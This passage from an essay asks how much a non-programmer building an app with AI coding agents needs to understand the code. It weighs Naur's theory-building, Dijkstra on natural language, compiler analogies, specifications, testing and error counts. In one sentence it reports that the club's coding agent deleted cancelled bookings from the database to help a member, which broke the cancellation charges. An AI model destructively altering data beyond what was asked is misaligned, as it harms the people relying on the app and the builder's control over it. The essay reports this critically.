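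Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, is more optimistic in the company's 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod*. When Claude uses a library he doesn't know, he asks what it is and why Claude chose it, and finds he learns faster this way. An engineer may now wait two years to find out whether a big design decision was good. If agents cut that to six months, Schluntz argues, the engineer could learn from four times as many decisions in the same period. He concedes that lazy people will learn very little. His argument is plausible for an engineer who reviews the code and asks about it, but less so for someone who does neither.

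The treasurer does get the hard cases, because a problem comes back to her only when the agent has failed to solve it, as happened with V5's 31 error messages. But she has more time than a plant operator. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The club can take its app offline for a week, go back to the old membership list and look for a programmer. So Bainbridge shows that somebody must be able to take over, but for a program like this that person doesn't have to be the builder.

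### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that a program depends on people even when it is running well. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers gain while making the program. He called this knowledge a "theory", in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Programmers who have the theory can explain which part of the real world each piece of code deals with, justify how the code is written, and see how best to change it.

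In one of Naur's examples, a new team had to extend a compiler that another team had written. The new team was highly motivated and had full documentation, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored features the documentation discussed at length and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original team spotted the problem instantly each time. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

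Naur argues that programs must change because the world changes, and that changing them well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. In his view, the criteria for such a resemblance cannot be written down, any more than they can for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. Documents therefore cannot hold the theory of the program, and the program depends on the people who hold it. Once they have gone, Naur calls the program dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results.

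By that standard, the club's booking app was never alive. The treasurer knows why the club charges for late cancellations, but doesn't know that the charges depend on the cancelled bookings in the database. When the agent deleted those bookings to help Tom, it made the kind of patch Naur describes.

Naur also says that a theory is "inextricably bound to human beings", but his reasoning shows only that nobody can put the whole theory into written rules. A language model learns to recognise resemblances from examples, as people learn to recognise faces, and not from written criteria, so an agent could in principle have a theory of a program. The best test is Naur's own: whether the agent can explain, justify and change the code. Agents can explain code readily, but in the *FeatureArc* experiment they rarely noticed their own earlier mistakes when they extended a program. An agent that starts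 a new session with only the files and some notes is also in much the same position as Naur's new team.

Agents have made it far cheaper to replace a program whose theory has been lost. In 1985, Naur advised a new team to discard such a program and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving it. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment at Cursor in which a large group of agents rebuilt SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. All four combinations of models that Lin tried eventually passed every test in a hidden set containing millions of database queries. The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565.

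The models had probably seen SQLite's code in training, which makes the result less impressive. The manual was also written by people who understood the program thoroughly. An agent could rebuild the booking app in an afternoon, but it would have to work from the treasurer's list of rules. If she left out the late-cancellation charge, the new app wouldn't include it. Being able to rebuild the app quickly makes it less important for her to understand the old code, but more important to keep a full record of what the program is for.

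### Errors that ordinary language lets in

Writing such a record in plain English has its own dangers. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to proposals for machines that people could instruct in ordinary language. He argued that a formal notation's few simple rules prevent many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. Giving up the notation removes that protection and adds the work of clearing up misunderstandings, so it could mean more work for people as well as machines.

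Dijkstra's evidence came from the history of mathematics. He thought Greek mathematics stopped advancing because it relied on words and pictures, and that modern symbols let schoolchildren do what only geniuses could do before.

The club's rules show what he meant. Suppose the treasurer writes, "Members aged 65 or over and committee members pay £20, unless they joined this year." In Python, that could be either of these:

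```python
reduced = (age >= 65 or on_committee) and not joined_this_year
reduced = age >= 65 or (on_committee and not joined_this_year)
```

A 70-year-old who joined in March pays £40 under the top line and £20 under the bottom one. Anyone writing the rule in Python has to choose one amount, but the treasurer can write both in English without noticing the conflict.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". They were difficult to make, but they have turned out to be easy to use, at least until exact details matter. A formal notation can force somebody to make a choice, but it can't ensure that the choice is right. Dijkstra accepted that a machine would still carry out nonsensical instructions in a formal language, and the scaffold calculator that multiplied by 2 instead of 4 was valid Python.

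Vibe coding still produces formal code, but the agent makes the choice about the 70-year-old, as it did with the date for the reduced fee. The treasurer can deal with this without learning Python, as long as she knows that the agent made a choice.

Sources disagree about how much detail the treasurer has to supply. A talk published by AI Engineer (2025) argues that a sufficiently robust specification can guide models to produce the same program in several languages, along with its documentation. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) replies that people are wrong to think specifications are simpler than code. They can both be partly right. The treasurer can let the agent lay out a form, because she would accept many different layouts, but she has to specify who gets the reduced fee. A specification can be much shorter than the code if whoever writes it knows which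 omissions matter.

### Nobody reads machine code

The most popular argument that delegation lowers the need for understanding is that programmers already rely on code they never read. Meske and colleagues recount that in the 1940s, people programmed a computer by setting switches and connecting cables. Assembly languages then gave each machine operation a short name, such as ADD. From the late 1950s, compilers let programmers write a single line in place of many machine instructions. The database language SQL later let them describe the result they wanted and leave the steps to the machine.

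Schluntz argues for going a step further. He supposes that early programmers checked the assembly code their compilers produced until programs became too big, and he expects the same to happen with AI. By his account, models in 2025 could do tasks that took a person about an hour, and that length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, they would be able to do a full eight-hour day's work in 21 months. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, which would reduce the 21 months to 12. In Schluntz's view, anyone who insists on reading every line will eventually hold everyone else up. He proposes to "forget that the code exists, but not that the product exists", and to check the product in ways that don't require reading the code.

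His team did this with a 22,000-line change to the software Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a way of training models. Claude wrote much of the change, but people spent days on the requirements. The team confined most of it to parts of the program that nothing else depended on, and read the parts that other code would build on. They also ran long stress tests and designed the system so that people could easily check its inputs and outputs. Schluntz says the team was as confident in it as in any other change.

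This is good evidence that experts can safely leave some code unread. But a compiler and an agent differ in ways that matter to someone who can't read code.

| | Compiler | Coding agent with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Code in a defined language | Ordinary language, files and earlier messages |
| What it does if a necessary fact is missing | Usually stops with an error | Asks, stops or picks something |
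| What counts as a correct result | A program that does what the code means | A program that does what the builder wants, including what she didn't say |
| Who finds its mistakes | Many people using the same compiler | Often one builder |

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that the crucial difference between compilers and language models is determinism. A compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and a language model generally does not. But a developer could set up a model to be deterministic, and the program it writes could still be wrong.

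Programmers can ignore machine code mainly because a compiler preserves the meaning of what they wrote. The language defines what `age >= 65` means, so any correct compiler will include a member who is exactly 65. If one doesn't, everyone can agree that it has a bug. But if the treasurer asks for "half price for pensioners", one agent might use 65 and another the state pension age. Both have followed the instruction, and nobody can say which program is right until the club decides what it meant by "pensioners".

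Lin also compares Cursor's agents to a compiler, because they break a goal into smaller and smaller tasks much as a compiler turns code into machine instructions through a series of steps. But Lin acknowledges that a compiler preserves meaning at every step, while the agents only probably do. In a hypothetical chain of 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of preserving the goal's meaning, the meaning would survive all 50 only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Cursor uses several kinds of review to catch mistakes along the way.

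Compilers have also earned trust over time. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) describes a reliable compiler as the product of a whole software community. When one programmer finds a mistake in a compiler, its maintainers can fix it for everyone, whereas the treasurer's fix to her app usually improves only that app.

### When agents ask, test and prove

Agents are getting better at turning prompts into precise instructions. An agent could ask the treasurer what she means by "pensioners" before it writes anything. In Li and colleagues' experiment with freelance jobs, asking questions closed about 62% of the gap between one model's results when given an incomplete request and its results when given every requirement. The rest presumably came from things the model didn't ask about.

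Tests can cover far more cases than the treasurer could try by hand. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes property-based testing, in which a developer states something that must always be true and a program checks it on thousands of random inputs. Its example is a function that sorts a list, and the property is that no item in the result is larger than the one after it. A function that always returned an empty list would also pass that test, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

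A formal proof also depends on the specification being right, but it makes the step from specification to code about as trustworthy as compiling, so the treasurer has little reason to read the code. It doesn't do the same for the step from what the club wants to the specification, because the club may not yet know what it wants. Breunig (2026), in *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, describes building from specifications as a feedback loop. The treasurer remembered family memberships only when she saw a form with room for one name. Proving that the code met the earlier specification would not have revealed the omission.

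### Relying on experts

Schluntz also compares the builder to a manager. A chief executive who can't do accounting still has to check the accountant's work, so he verifies a few figures he understands. A product manager who can't read the code tries out the feature. People have managed experts this way for centuries, so it seems odd to demand that a builder understand everything an agent does.

Such checks work well for errors that turn up in many places. If one payment in 50 is wrong, the treasurer has a 33% chance of finding at least one wrong payment by checking 20 at random (1 − 0.98²⁰), and an 87% chance by checking 100. But they work badly for a single hidden fault. For example, checking every payment wouldn't show her who else can read the database.

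A client who hires an engineer relies on more than his own checks. The engineer has qualifications, a reputation to protect and often insurance, and another engineer can inspect the work. If something goes wrong, the client can sue. An AI agent offers none of this unless the company that sells it does, and the terms of service usually disclaim liability. In other ways an agent is easier to supervise. It will answer 50 questions about its work for very little money, and the user can ask another agent for a second opinion without worrying about causing offence.

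The comparison therefore supports the treasurer if she pays a programmer to check the login and the database, but much less if she relies on the agent alone. Schluntz himself says that vibe coding for production isn't for everybody. He thinks fully non-technical people shouldn't try to build a business from scratch this way, because they can't ask the right questions. He was talking about the models of 2025 and expected people to trust later ones with more. He also said that nobody could yet check a program for technical debt (shortcuts that make it harder to change later) without reading the code.

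### Better models and untrained readers

Perhaps the treasurer should wait for better models. An untrained person who reads code will find few of its faults, and each new model makes fewer faults. Suppose an app has 20 serious faults, and the treasurer could find one of them after a short course. If a new model made half as many, the app would have ten fewer. On these invented figures, she would do better to switch models than to take the course.

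This is a strong argument against telling every builder to learn to read code. In the trading experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 failed silently far less often than a cheaper model, and a beginner reading the code would probably not make that much difference. But programming knowledge has other uses. The Zurich students never saw any code, yet those who knew more about programming built better apps.

A better model also won't have the club's rules unless somebody supplies them. Anthropic's finding that expertise in the task mattered more than having a software job suggests this kind of knowledge will keep its value. If models make fewer ordinary mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from what the builder left out.

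### Tasks that no computer can check

How much models improve may depend on the kind of task. Some tasks are verifiable, meaning a computer can quickly check whether the result is right, as when a program has to pass a fixed set of tests. Others are open-ended, and judging the result takes time and expertise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds.

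Part of their evidence comes from research papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which leading agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Newsroom America reports similar results from the evaluation group METR. Models tried to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful.

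Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at tasks that are hard to check and still be improving at them. He estimates that it is only a couple of years behind on these tasks, and argues that verifiability is a matter of degree. He allows that a few abilities, such as research taste and conceptual reasoning, may be improving more slowly than the rest.

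Two papers are too few to settle this, and an unsolved research question is much harder than a membership app. Most of the app is routine engineering, which the agents in that study managed by themselves. The chasm is more likely to matter when somebody has to judge whether the app suits the club, for example whether older members will find it too confusing.

Some of the treasurer's questions, such as whether a member who resigns in June gets a refund, have no right answer for an agent to find until the committee makes a rule. The committee would have to make that rule even if Todd were right about every ability he discusses.

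### One program and all programs

Even if each program needs less human understanding, society may need more in total, because people will make more programs. The total number of errors is the number of programs multiplied by the average number of errors in each. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Programs | Serious errors in each | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 10 | 10 million |
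| After | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |

If errors per program fall tenfold while the number of programs grows a hundredfold, total errors rise tenfold. Each builder is better off, but a regulator or a hospital's security team has ten times as many errors to deal with. Total errors fall only if errors per program shrink by a larger factor than the number of programs grows.

One reason to expect growth, according to Schluntz, is that people build features they would not have attempted before when a feature takes a day instead of two weeks. Lovable reported 1.2 million new projects a week in November. At that rate, its users would create about 62 million in a year, roughly as many as in the company's history up to August.

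Errors can increase without increasing harm. If 99 million of the 100 million programs are experiments that nobody depends on, the other million contain a million serious errors. That is a tenth of the original number, assuming people depended on all the earlier programs. Many new programs will also replace paper lists and spreadsheets that had their own errors.

If a programmer spent three hours reviewing each of Lovable's new projects, a week's worth would take 3.6 million hours, or 90,000 programmers working 40 hours each, which nobody is going to pay for. If only one project in 20 holds other people's data, reviewing just those would take 4,500 programmers. That share may be too low, since nearly 5% of the Lovable projects in the German analysis sent out records containing email addresses, and others presumably hold personal data without exposing it.

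Safer defaults on the platforms would reduce this number, though a mistake in a default would affect every app that relied on it. The engineers who set the defaults and the remaining reviewers would both need long practice with code. If Bainbridge is right, fewer people will get that practice as agents take over routine work.
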